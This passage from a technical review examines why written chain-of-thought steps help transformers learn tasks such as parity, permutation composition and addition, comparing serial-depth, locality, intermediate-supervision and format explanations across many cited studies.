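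Low globality didn't guarantee that the models could handle longer chains. On the cycle task with 24 nodes, a model trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed an "inductive scratchpad", in which the model sees only the question and the most recent state when it writes the next one. A model trained this way generalised to twelve steps. Models trained on parity with up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55, and models trained on addition with numbers of up to 10 digits generalised to 18.

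An ordinary scratchpad gives the model about as many serial steps as an inductive one, so extra depth doesn't explain this improvement. The improvement probably comes from limiting what each step can read, but the method also renumbers positions at every step, so the model doesn't have to learn new position vectors for longer chains.

### When a problem doesn't require steps

Four layers can compute parity in principle, so a lack of serial expressivity can't explain why a transformer with a dozen layers fails to learn the parity of 40 bits but succeeds once it writes running parities. A plausible explanation is that each prediction then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin similarly point out that expressivity results correctly predict that parity is easy with written steps, but don't predict that it is hard without them.

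Training can also produce such direct solutions. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a simplified four-layer transformer first learned to compute the parity of 16 out of 30 bits by writing out the steps, and then trained with fewer and fewer of them. By the end it answered directly with 100% accuracy. Each layer combined the previous layer's results in pairs, as in the pairing method.

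This reasoning requires a construction that fits the network being studied. A proof that some constant number of layers is enough doesn't show that four are, and a construction may need more precision or width than a real model has. These problems matter little for parity on a few dozen bits, but they may matter a lot for less familiar problems.

### Where depth and locality predict the same gain

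Composing permutations of five objects is as sensitive as parity, because replacing any one permutation in the list with a different one changes the result. If the permutations are random, knowing all but one of them leaves every result equally likely. But each written step depends only on the previous result and the next permutation. Locality therefore predicts that models will struggle to learn to compose long lists directly and that written steps will help. The argument from serial depth predicts the same thing, so a gain from written steps doesn't favour either explanation.

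He and colleagues included a task that shows how similar the two can look. Each item combines an even permutation of four objects with a number on a five-hour clock, which gives 60 possibilities, as many as there are even permutations of five objects. A constant-depth circuit can compose these items, however long the list. Their four-layer models had these accuracies on lists of 128 items:

| Task | Constant-depth circuit? | Without steps | With steps |
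|---|---|---|---|
| 60-hour clock | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations of four objects, with a clock | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| Even permutations of five objects | Probably not | about 2% | 100% |

A model would score 25% by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and then guessing among the four remaining possibilities. He and colleagues conclude that the models didn't learn the shallow circuit, even with labels at every position. Written steps raised accuracy by 75 points on a task that in principle doesn't need them. However, the circuit might require more than four layers, so the result doesn't completely rule out that these models were too shallow.

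Another of their experiments points more clearly to locality. They trained four-layer models to compose even permutations of five objects while writing only some of the running results. Models that wrote every second result stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every result succeeded. A half-length chain also grows with the input, yet He and colleagues present its failure as evidence that a chain must grow with the input. Depth probably doesn't explain the failure, because a half-length chain requires the model to combine only three permutations per step, and four-layer models in the same study could follow about 30 in a single pass when given labels at every position. But writing every second result instead of every result raises the number of cases to learn from 60² (3,600) to 60³ (216,000).

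Direct answers still depended heavily on the number of layers in the earlier comparison of these models. Two-layer models could track only about 8 permutations, however long the list was, and eight-layer models about 110. Functional locality can explain why later running results are harder to learn than earlier ones, but it gives no particular reason for the limit to rise so steeply with depth.

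## Intermediate supervision: more labels for the same problem

Training on written steps also gives the model more labels. For an eight-bit string, for example, it gets eight running parities instead of one final parity. If a model trained to answer directly failed only because it lacked these labels, the gain from written steps would be weak evidence of a depth limit.

### Training without a serial chain

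Under teacher forcing, the network learns all eight running parities in parallel. No training update runs the 48-layer path that a six-layer network can use when it generates the chain, so training with steps needs no more serial computation than training without them. With steps, the six layers learn eight easy functions instead of one hard one.

The steps that the network learned separately have to work together when it reads its own output. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, measured with the correct earlier steps as input (teacher forcing). This is because a model that gets every step right under teacher forcing also writes the correct chain by itself. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% for each, at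 most 3.1% of the final answers are wrong.

### Parity of a hidden subset

Wies and colleagues used this bound to compare learning with and without labelled steps. In their task, the parity depends on only half of the d bits in a string, and the learner has to find out which ones. The labelled steps are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on. A 64-bit string has 32 relevant bits, which gives 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 labels.

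With these labels, a simple recurrent network provably learns the task in a number of updates polynomial in d. With final answers alone, the error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates is exponential in d. This second result assumes gradient descent on the average over all the data, and it holds for networks of any depth. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, and the parities of different subsets are uncorrelated. The gradient from final answers is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and small numerical errors are enough to hide the difference.

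A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector forward as it goes. Even when it answers directly, it takes a serial step for every bit, which is enough to keep a running parity. So the labels in this proof don't help by making up for a shortage of serial steps.

Wies and colleagues found the same gap in a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model with twelve layers. On 32-bit strings, it learned the task easily when the intermediate steps were labelled, but when trained only on final answers it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. The answer depends on sixteen of the bits, which can be combined in pairs in four rounds, so twelve layers should be enough.

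They then generalised the positive result to every problem in P by labelling the output of each gate in a circuit that solves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems can't be learned efficiently from final answers alone. But the theorem requires each label to depend on only a few earlier results, because the bound on training time grows exponentially with that number. The labels help because each one is easy to learn from those earlier results, so the theorem is as much evidence for the value of locality as for the value of extra labels.

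Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved three related results for the parity of k unknown bits out of d:

1. Without labelled steps, the difficulty remains when the training set is finite. For exponentially large training sets, no polynomial number of updates is enough. For smaller ones, they proved a weaker, polynomial lower bound.
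2. With labelled steps and teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update, from slightly more than d² examples.
3. With labelled steps but no teacher forcing, it can learn the task in log₂ k updates, if a filter blanks out later steps until the earlier ones have become informative.

One update is enough in the second result because the labels distinguish the right pair of bits from the wrong ones. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, parity is a product. When a label is the product of bits 1 and 4, multiplying it by those two bits gives +1 in every example, so the total over 100,000 examples is 100,000. For a wrong pair, the products are +1 and −1 about equally often, and the total is typically about 300 above or below zero. The gradient contains such totals, so the first update already moves attention towards the right pair.

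Kim and Suzuki also trained four versions of their transformer on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits:

| Training method | Labels for steps? | Earlier steps the model sees in training | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | Its own | No |
| Labelled steps | Yes | Its own | No |
| Labelled steps, teacher forcing | Yes | The correct ones | Yes |
| Labelled steps, filter | Yes | Its own, once informative | Yes |

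The model in the first row had enough serial steps. It ran 31 times before answering, feeding its results back each time, and only its final answer was compared with the label. The teacher-forced model runs the same way at test time and solves the task, so weights that solve it exist for both models, but training on final answers failed to find them. Using several layers instead of repeated passes didn't help either.

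The second row shows that labels alone aren't enough. This model had the correct result as a target at every step, but it had to compute each step from its own incorrect earlier results. Its error on the steps fell, but its final answer didn't improve. These networks are much simpler than a language model. Their attention depends only on position, a fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity, and the results they pass on are numbers rather than tokens. Still, the experiment separates the effect of labels from the effect of serial steps more cleanly than a comparison of direct answers with chain-of-thought answers does.

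### What a chain reveals

In the parity task, the final answers contain enough information to identify the relevant bits. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations, can identify them from a number of examples proportional to d. Their network failed with 100,000 examples because gradient descent couldn't extract that information. On other problems, labelled steps supply information that the same number of final answers doesn't contain.

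In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) worked out how large this advantage can be. They consider an unknown rule that reads a string of bits and writes the next one. Applying the rule T times gives a chain whose last bit is the answer. The learner knows which class the rule comes from and sees either whole chains or only final answers. In both cases, it must predict the final answer for new inputs.

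If the class is simple enough to learn from single steps, the number of chains needed doesn't depend on their length. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

(c / ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

chains, where c depends on the class but not on T. The proof turns each chain into T ordinary examples, one for each next bit, all of which come from the same rule. With final answers only, the number of examples can grow in proportion to T but no faster. Hanneke and colleagues proved that almost any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class.

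One of their constructions shows where the linear growth comes from. The rule contains an infinite string of bits. If the input is the beginning of that string, the rule writes the next bit. Otherwise it writes 0. Suppose the string starts with 100 zeros and T is 100. For an input of one zero the answer is bit 101, for two zeros it is bit 102, and for 100 zeros it is bit 200. These answers can be any combination of zeros and ones, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. But the chain that starts from 100 zeros contains all of them.

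This theory is only about the number of training examples needed, not computing time or the network's structure, so it applies equally to a model with two layers and one with two hundred. It also doesn't predict that labelled steps always save data, because for some classes the number of final answers needed for learning stays constant as chains get longer.

### Labels without written steps

To test whether written steps help only by supplying labels, Li and colleagues added a third condition in which the model trains on the intermediate results but never reads them. If x₁…xₙ is the problem and c₁, c₂ and so on are the correct steps, the training losses are:

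| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| Direct answer ("base") | −ln p(answer given x₁…xₙ) |
| Prefix labels ("hint") | average over i of −ln p(cᵢ given x₁…xᵢ) |
| Written steps ("cot") | average over j of −ln p(cⱼ given x₁…xₙ and c₁…cⱼ₋₁) |

In the earlier example with four permutations, a model with prefix labels reads the left-hand column and predicts the running result after each row. It has the same targets as a model that writes its steps, but the right-hand column never becomes part of its input. This design requires each step to correspond to a position in the problem, which is possible for the four tasks Li and colleagues chose but not for chains of thought in general.

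| Task | Intermediate results | Believed to be serial? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 2 or 7 | Running remainder | No |
| Composing permutations of five objects | Running composition | Yes |
| Repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime | Each remainder | Yes |
| Finding the output of a circuit | Each gate's type, input values and output | Yes |

In the squaring task, for example, starting from 3 and working modulo 11 gives 9, then 4 (because 81 is 7 × 11 + 4), then 5.

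They trained a new model for each task, input length and number of layers, keeping the width at 512. Each model had up to a million updates on batches of 64 fresh examples, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a training set. Training on prefix labels always led to higher accuracy than training on final answers alone, which confirms that extra labels help even when the model can't use them as input.

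Writing out steps raised accuracy further on all three tasks believed to be serial, especially in shallow networks. On permutation composition, accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20% even with prefix labels, which is what a model would get by guessing each number from 1 to 5. On repeated squaring, one layer was enough when the model wrote its steps. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to expressivity, because the prefix-label models had the same information about the correct intermediate results.

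### Equal labels, unequal difficulty

The two sets of labels contain the same results, but the prefix labels are mostly harder to predict. For a prefix label at position i, the network must combine i permutations in one pass. For a written step, it combines only the previous result and the next permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a written step has 120², or 14,400, possible cases. A prefix label at the fourth position already has 120⁴, or about 207 million, more than the 64 million lists in a full training run.

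Early prefix labels are easy, and the network can build on them to some extent because later positions can read the vectors at earlier ones. But each step of passing a running result along the list uses at least one layer, unless the network learns to combine results in pairs. Writing the result down removes this limit and turns the next label into a problem with two inputs.

Switching from prefix labels to written steps therefore changes both serial depth and locality. The comparison rules out the number of labels as the whole explanation, but it can't show whether the prefix-label models had too few layers or their labels were just too hard to learn. Unlike prefix labels, written steps also add positions.

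He and colleagues used the same kind of labels and concluded that the failures of their direct models were "not due to insufficient training signal". But their four-layer models also failed on the permutations of four objects with a clock, a task that in principle doesn't require written steps. The labels may therefore have been too hard to learn from.

Li and colleagues' results on addition modulo 7 also fit poorly with a pure depth explanation. Shallow networks with prefix labels did well at moderate lengths, but written steps did much better on long inputs. This task is easy to compute in parallel, so the gain from written steps probably has a cause other than limited depth, and that cause could also contribute to the gains on the serial tasks.

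The squaring task may not be serial in the form Li and colleagues used. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut for very large numbers with particular properties, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly meet these conditions. All their numbers are below 1,000, so the sequence of remainders soon starts to repeat. The answer then depends only on the starting number, the prime and where the count of squarings falls in the cycle. In principle, a constant-depth network could store the cycles and count to the right place. This might take far more parameters than their models had, but the possibility means that the gain on this task isn't clear evidence for serial computation.

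The three conditions also differ in scoring, because only the models that write steps received the correct earlier steps in testing. Grading them on the last step alone would have been far too generous. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, split a model's error into the part that remains when the earlier steps are correct and the part that comes from following its own wrong steps. They proved the second part can be arbitrarily large even when the first is zero.

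Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving credit only when the whole chain was correct. The model would produce the same chain by itself if it always wrote its most likely token. Their score is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of the final answer, and the scoring method doesn't explain the advantage of written steps.

### Learning curves

If labelled steps make a problem easier to learn, the benefit should also show in how quickly accuracy rises. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, followed this in 12-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on an artificial world of 1,000 entities. The models saw every basic fact, such as an entity's height, but saw questions that combine facts for only 90% of the entities. The test questions were about the other 10%. After 200,000 updates, the results on these were:

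| Task | Direct answer | Answer after written steps | Written steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sorting three entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Sorting four entities | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Following two relations in turn | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |
| Finding the entity that meets three conditions | 0% | 7% | 84% |

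The sorting scores give partial credit for each entity in the right place. All models, with or without steps, scored 100% on questions about the entities they had trained on.

The task with two relations needs only two look-ups in sequence, and the network has twelve layers. The failure on new entities therefore more likely comes from where the network stores its facts, although Pengmei and colleagues take the result as a sign that written steps make the transformer more expressive. To answer directly, the network has to look up the second fact in later layers than the first, and training never required it to do that for the held-out entities. If it writes the intermediate entity, it can look up the second fact from the first layer onwards, as it did when it learned the fact.

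In the last two rows, the models usually wrote the correct list of entities for each condition but couldn't find the entity that appeared in all the lists. The labels had made every step easy except the last. This fits the theorem by Wies and colleagues, which guarantees a benefit only if every step, including the answer, depends on just a few earlier results.

To compare learning speeds, Pengmei and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy after t updates:

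accuracy = A / (1 + exp(−s × (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here A is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, s is its steepness, and t₀ is the number of updates at which accuracy reaches half of A. For sorting with written steps and the smallest training set, t₀ rose from 86,000 for three entities to 200,000 for five. A training set three and a half times as large lowered these numbers to 55,000 and 118,000. Both kinds of model learned to find the largest of three, but the one with written steps learned sooner. The slowest of these curves had reached only its halfway point when training ended, so its estimated final accuracy is an extrapolation.

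The curves also showed a phase in which models gave correct answers after wrong steps. This phase lasted longer on harder tasks and shrank with further training. A model that answers correctly after an incorrect chain can't have got the answer by following that chain. Serial computation through the text therefore can't fully explain why models in this phase are more accurate with written steps than when they answer directly.

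### When labels are too easy

Teacher forcing can also make labelled steps useless. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) uses the same kind of graph as Xu and colleagues, with several arms of equal length, but the model must write out the whole arm that ends at a given target, starting from the centre. Once the model has the correct first node after the centre, it can find each later node by looking up one connection from the node before. Teacher forcing always supplies that previous node, so the model learns only this lookup. Choosing the first node requires tracing the arm back from the target, and each problem has only one label for that choice.

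Eight-layer models trained in this way did no better than choosing an arm at random, even on graphs with nine nodes. When Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier nodes during training, the models learned to solve small graphs. To predict a node without its predecessor, a model has to trace part of the arm back from the target, which helps train it to make the first choice. The number of labels, the number of layers and the length of the written answer all stayed the same. Labels therefore help when they divide the hard part of the problem into smaller parts, which even a large number of labels may not do.

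### Chains learned from final answers

A reverse control keeps the written steps but removes their labels. The model can write any text before its answer and is rewarded only if the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. If the model learns to solve a task this way that it can't learn to answer directly, labelled steps can't explain its success.

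Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that this can work. They analysed a simplified one-layer transformer on a task that involves following connections through a graph, which it can't solve without written steps. Although the rewards depended only on the final answer, the model learned to follow the graph one node at a time, and this method also worked on longer paths than those in training. The model learned this only if the training data contained enough examples that need few steps, and learning becomes infeasible as their share goes to zero.

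If an untrained model chooses among three options at each step and only one is right, it completes a two-step problem roughly once in 9 attempts and a ten-step problem roughly once in 59,049, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from if it trained only on ten-step problems. When the mixture includes short problems, the model can learn single steps first and then use them in longer chains.

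The final answer to a one-step problem also works much like a label for one step of a longer problem. Removing the labelled steps therefore doesn't remove all intermediate supervision if the training data contains easy problems. Kim and Suzuki's first model had neither labelled steps nor easy problems, since every example was the parity of the same 32 bits, and it failed despite its 31 passes. Abbe and colleagues' theorem about intermediate tokens without guidance is consistent with this result.

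In practice, developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already been trained on many worked solutions, so these models don't provide a clean test either. He and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, first training transformers to write running results for lists of 32 even permutations, then continuing with rewards for final answers only. The models ended at 71% to 80% accuracy, but fell to between 1.4% and 1.9%, where chance is 1.7%, when the researchers replaced the chain with text that contained no results. The rewards had not taught the models to answer directly, but the models had no need to learn this because they could always write their steps during training.

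## Format: order, notation and familiar text

Writing out steps also changes the format of the text. A pure format change alters only how the text looks. Each prediction still depends on the same earlier items, and no additional results pass from one forward pass to the next. Examples are putting dollar signs around a sum, labelling each digit with a letter, or writing parities as + and − instead of 0 and 1. Such symbols may add tokens, but they carry no results, so they don't lengthen the chain of computation. Writing the digits of a sum from right to left uses the same symbols but changes the information needed to predict each one, so it changes locality as well as format.

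A comparison has a format confound if its two conditions differ in format and researchers attribute the resulting difference to something else. This is always a risk when researchers compare direct answers with written steps.

### Addition in two directions

To add 458 and 347 by hand, one starts with the units:

| Place | Digits to add | Carry in | Digit of the sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
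| Units | 8 + 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

A model writes three tokens whether it gives the sum forwards (8, 0, 5) or backwards (5, 0, 8). In the forward order, the first token, 8, depends on a carry that starts in the units. If the second number were 341, the units would produce no carry and the sum would be 799. A model writing forwards therefore has to take all six digits into account before it writes anything.

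In the backward order, the 5 depends only on the 8 and the 7. When the model reaches the hundreds, it can work out the carry from the digit it has just written. The tens digits 5 and 4 make 9, but the model wrote 0, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must go to the hundreds. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, proved that for numbers of any length, the leading digit can depend on every digit of both numbers, whereas a model that works backwards needs only two digits and a carry at each step. That makes 200 possible cases per step, compared with 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers.

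Reversal also gives the hardest digit more serial steps. If a six-layer model writes a three-digit answer forwards, it computes the hundreds digit in one pass through six layers. If it writes the answer backwards, it produces the other two digits first, and intermediate results can pass through 18 layers before it writes the hundreds digit. So reversal doesn't cleanly separate locality from depth, even though both orders use the same number of tokens.

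For addition, however, depth probably isn't the obstacle. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that adds in the forward order. They used RASP-L, a programming language that has no loops and in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, so a fixed number of layers is enough in principle, however long the numbers are. The program is much longer than the one they wrote for the backward order.

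### Dollar signs

Lee and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. With 10,000 training examples, the models were 87.18% accurate when they wrote the digits of the sum in the usual order and 99.97% when they wrote them in reverse.

This comparison is also confounded by format, because the backward examples had a dollar sign at each end and the forward ones did not. In a separate test, adding the dollar signs to the forward format raised its accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%, which removed about four-fifths of the errors. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length worked equally well. Neither change gives the network any intermediate result. The dollar signs therefore accounted for most of the 13-point gap, though the backward order was still better when both formats had them, especially with few training examples. Lee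 and colleagues report these results in an appendix and say they kept the forward format without dollar signs as a baseline because it represents conventional data.

They also tested two scratchpads. The short one records the sum and the carry for each place, and the detailed one spells out every operation.

| Format | Tokens per example | Examples needed to learn addition | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
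| Forwards | 13 | Never fully learned | – |
| Backwards | 15 | 2,500 to more than 4,000 | 37,500 to more than 60,000 |
| Short scratchpad | 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 281 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

The backward order has a range because Lee and colleagues give two different figures. After reading the problem, a model with the detailed scratchpad generates 258 tokens, and one that writes the answer backwards generates 6. Both learn to add almost perfectly. The longer text reduces the number of examples a model needs, but each example takes so much more compute that the backward order takes the least compute to train. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would see a clear gain from writing out steps, and might wrongly conclude that six layers are too few to add three-digit numbers directly.

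Rearranging a problem can help even if the rearranged text contains no new results. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. In one format, the model first regroups the digits by place. For 458 + 347 + 120 + 236, it would write:

100(4 + 3 + 1 + 2) + 10(5 + 4 + 2 + 3) + 1(8 + 7 + 0 + 6) = 1161

This format cut training from about 60,000 updates to 10,000, even though everything before the equals sign except the place values is just digits copied from the question. Training took only 1,000 updates with a format that also adds up the groups. With the regrouped digits alone, the model learned faster but didn't adopt the method that the layout suggests. It still learned the high digits before the low ones, the opposite of the order in which a person would work.

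### Labels on digits

Zhou and colleagues studied whether transformers can solve longer problems than those they were trained on. They labelled each digit with a letter for its place, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 and the answer, written backward, is b1a9. The labels give no information about the sum itself, but they let the model find the digits it has to add by matching letters instead of counting positions.

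Without labels, the models did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than any in training. With labels, they could add random numbers longer than those in training, whether they wrote the digits forwards or backwards. Carries in random numbers rarely travel far, so Zhou and colleagues also tested sums such as 381 + 619, in which a carry runs through every place. On these sums, most models that wrote backwards added 50-digit numbers perfectly once their training included numbers of more than 40 digits, but models that wrote forwards failed.

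They then changed the training examples for the forward order so that long carries were as common as short ones. The models now succeeded on longer numbers in this order too, even when a carry ran through every place. The network, the format and the number of passes were unchanged, so the earlier failure didn't come from having too few layers.

For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit and had the model write intermediate steps. The string 0 0 1 1 0 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0, and the model writes + c − d +. It starts with + for even, then, for each 1, copies its label and switches the sign. Models without a scratchpad couldn't fit the training strings. With this scratchpad, every model trained on strings of up to 40 bits was perfect on 50-bit strings. Another scratchpad, which began with the number of ones modulo 10, was much shorter but took longer to learn, and it didn't work on longer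 strings. Both scratchpads contain a useful intermediate result, but the model needs the whole string to compute the count and only one label and one sign to compute each running parity.

### Steps that make a task harder

Zhou and colleagues also found that written steps lowered accuracy on one task, naming the most frequent letter in a string. For a b b c b a c b, the answer is b. Transformers learned to do this without written steps and could handle much longer strings than those in training. Even models trained on strings of at most 10 letters reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60.

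Zhou and colleagues then trained models to write intermediate results in sorted order before answering. These models learned much more slowly and did worse on longer strings, even when only the final answer counted. Models that listed the letters in order of appearance, which requires no sorting, also did much worse than models that answered directly.

A scratchpad can lower accuracy, because the model has to learn to write it and wrong entries can lead to a wrong answer. If serial computation were all that mattered, a scratchpad could be useless but not harmful, because the network could ignore it and answer as before. In Zhou and colleagues' account, steps help if they replace a long program with several short ones, and hurt if writing them takes a more complicated program than answering the original question does. The experiment shows that adding serial steps can raise or lower accuracy,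 depending on how hard each step is to predict. It doesn't show what happens on tasks that exceed a network's depth, because the most frequent letter is easy to find in one pass.

Lee and colleagues found the same for subtraction when they compared two detailed scratchpads. One works through the digits from right to left and corrects the result at the end if it should be negative. For 128 − 367, it gets 1, then 6 with a borrow, then −3, and finishes with −300 + 61 = −239. The other starts by deciding which number is larger and swaps them if necessary. This is closer to what people do, but the models were considerably less accurate with it. Most of their errors came from the initial comparison, which can depend on all the digits. The later steps were usually correct.

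Writing out steps also helps little when the steps are no easier than the question. Lee and colleagues had models calculate sines by writing out terms of a series, which involves raising decimals to high powers. After training on 1,000 examples, the largest version of GPT-3 came within 0.005 of the correct sine in 85.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 72.8% when it wrote out the terms.

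### Missing steps and unfamiliar lengths

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained six-layer transformers on two tasks at two lengths each, then tested them on a length in between. In one task, the model finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be made by deleting numbers from a list. In the other, it counts the routes along a row of squares that avoid forbidden squares, using moves of one, two or three squares.

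| Task | Length | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing sequence | 4 and 16 (trained) | 97% | 99.5% |
| Increasing sequence | 10 (new) | 14% | 75% |
| Counting routes | 20 and 40 (trained) | 83% | 100% |
| Counting routes | 30 (new) | 21% | 81% |

A network that can handle a list of 16 numbers has enough layers for a list of 10. A shortage of depth therefore can't explain why direct accuracy fell to 14%, or why accuracy was 61 points higher with written steps. Written steps did better despite stricter scoring, which also checked some of the intermediate results. More data hardly helped the direct models, which still reached only about 30% at the new lengths with 10 million training examples.

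A plausible explanation is that a list of 10 is unfamiliar as a whole, but each written step resembles steps the model has seen. This fits the locality explanation. Researchers who tested only length 10 would see the model fail without written steps and succeed with them, and they could easily mistake an effect of unfamiliar length for a limit on depth.

Wang and colleagues also deleted steps at random from the training solutions. Models generalised best with all the steps, and keeping only 30% or 50% hurt performance at the new lengths. In a study by He and colleagues, models composing permutations also failed if they wrote only every second result. But random deletion both makes the remaining steps larger and prevents the model from predicting which step comes next, so part of the harm may come from the irregular format.

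### Worked examples in a prompt

Large language models have already read many worked solutions, so examples in a prompt may simply tell them which kind of text to produce. Wei and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the examples they gave to LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Its accuracies, in percent, were:

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS (easier word problems) | Joining last letters of words | Coin flips |
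|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

In the last row, the prompt contains the same explanations as in the second, but the model has to answer before it writes its own. Accuracy was about the same as with no explanations, or lower. So the gain depends on the model writing the steps before it answers, and doesn't come from reading worked solutions in the prompt or being reminded of relevant knowledge.

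The equation-only results show that notation matters less on easy problems. An equation alone gave about half the gain of full steps on MAWPS and most of the gain on two other sets of short problems, but none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one of their examples, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Writing only an equation, the model gave 4 + 20 × 0.25, apparently mistaking the minutes for points, but it solved the problem when it worked through the story in sentences. The sentences gave the model more serial steps and also let it translate the story into arithmetic in smaller parts.

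Different wording produced gains of different sizes. Three of the paper's authors each wrote their own steps for the same example problems. With these steps, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K, at least twice its score without steps. On the coin flips, it scored 99.6% with one author's examples, 77.5% with another's and 71.4% with the third's. The task was the same each time, so the size of a gain can't be a direct measure of how much serial computation a task needs. In another trial, two authors failed to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

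The examples don't even have to be correct. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters examples whose reasoning made no sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then takes away an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. The results on 800 GSM8K problems were:

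| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.4% |
| Correct steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that the model keeps more than 80% of its normal performance when the steps are invalid. As a share of the gain over the score without steps, the figure is lower but still large, at 73%. They conclude that the model could already reason about such problems, and that the examples mainly specify an output format that keeps its text orderly and relevant.

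But when the model answered correctly after seeing invalid examples, the steps it wrote were almost always valid. It had copied the practice of writing steps but not the faulty logic, so the format of the examples was not what solved the problem. With examples about a different problem, it often wrote steps unrelated to the question and did worse than with no steps. The experiment therefore separates what gets a model to write steps from how those steps affect its answers. It doesn't show whether valid steps help by adding depth or by making each prediction easier.

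### Wrong steps and final answer lines

Lee and colleagues also trained models on wrong steps. They replaced the digit sums, the carries or both in the short addition scratchpad with random values, but kept the final answer correct. Models trained this way needed more examples but still learned to add perfectly. Since random steps contain no usable results, the network must have computed the sum from the question rather than from the written steps. It may have used the extra positions to do this, as some models do with filler tokens. High accuracy after a chain of thought therefore doesn't show that the model needed the steps it wrote, at least for three-digit addition.

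To test which steps a language model relies on, researchers often give it a finished solution, alter some of the steps and measure how much accuracy falls. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a format confound in such tests. Solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line that states the answer, and the late steps had seemed essential mostly because they included that line. When Garcia altered the last third of each solution, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell by 76 percentage points. Without the answer line, the same kind of alteration lowered it by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

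Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but a model with 14 billion did so in 30% and one with 32 billion in about 1%. The confound may therefore matter little for larger models. On artificial problems whose last steps don't state the answer, altering the first third of the solution lowered scores by 77 points, so the models depended on written results when they couldn't copy the answer.

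In these tests a model reads solutions supplied to it, and it may use steps differently when it writes its own. Garcia found that models had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of the solutions they wrote. A model can compute through its steps as it writes and still tend to copy an answer line when given one.

### Is a direct answer just unfamiliar text?

Chain of thought might help only because models have had little training in answering directly, since people seldom write down the answer to a seven-step problem without any working. This would explain why large models can produce steps from a handful of examples, even invalid ones. It could also explain why direct accuracy falls as problems get longer, because short problems probably appear with immediate answers more often than long ones do.

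Training on one format can make a model depend on it. Small transformers trained by He and colleagues failed on the 60-hour clock task when the researchers erased the models' written steps, but models trained to answer directly solved it. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on three-digit addition learned four-digit addition fastest when the format stayed the same, and that models trained on the detailed scratchpad had trouble switching to another format.

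Their results with GPT-3 suggest that familiarity can even outweigh easier steps. They trained its largest version, Davinci, on 1,000 examples in each format:

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Short scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
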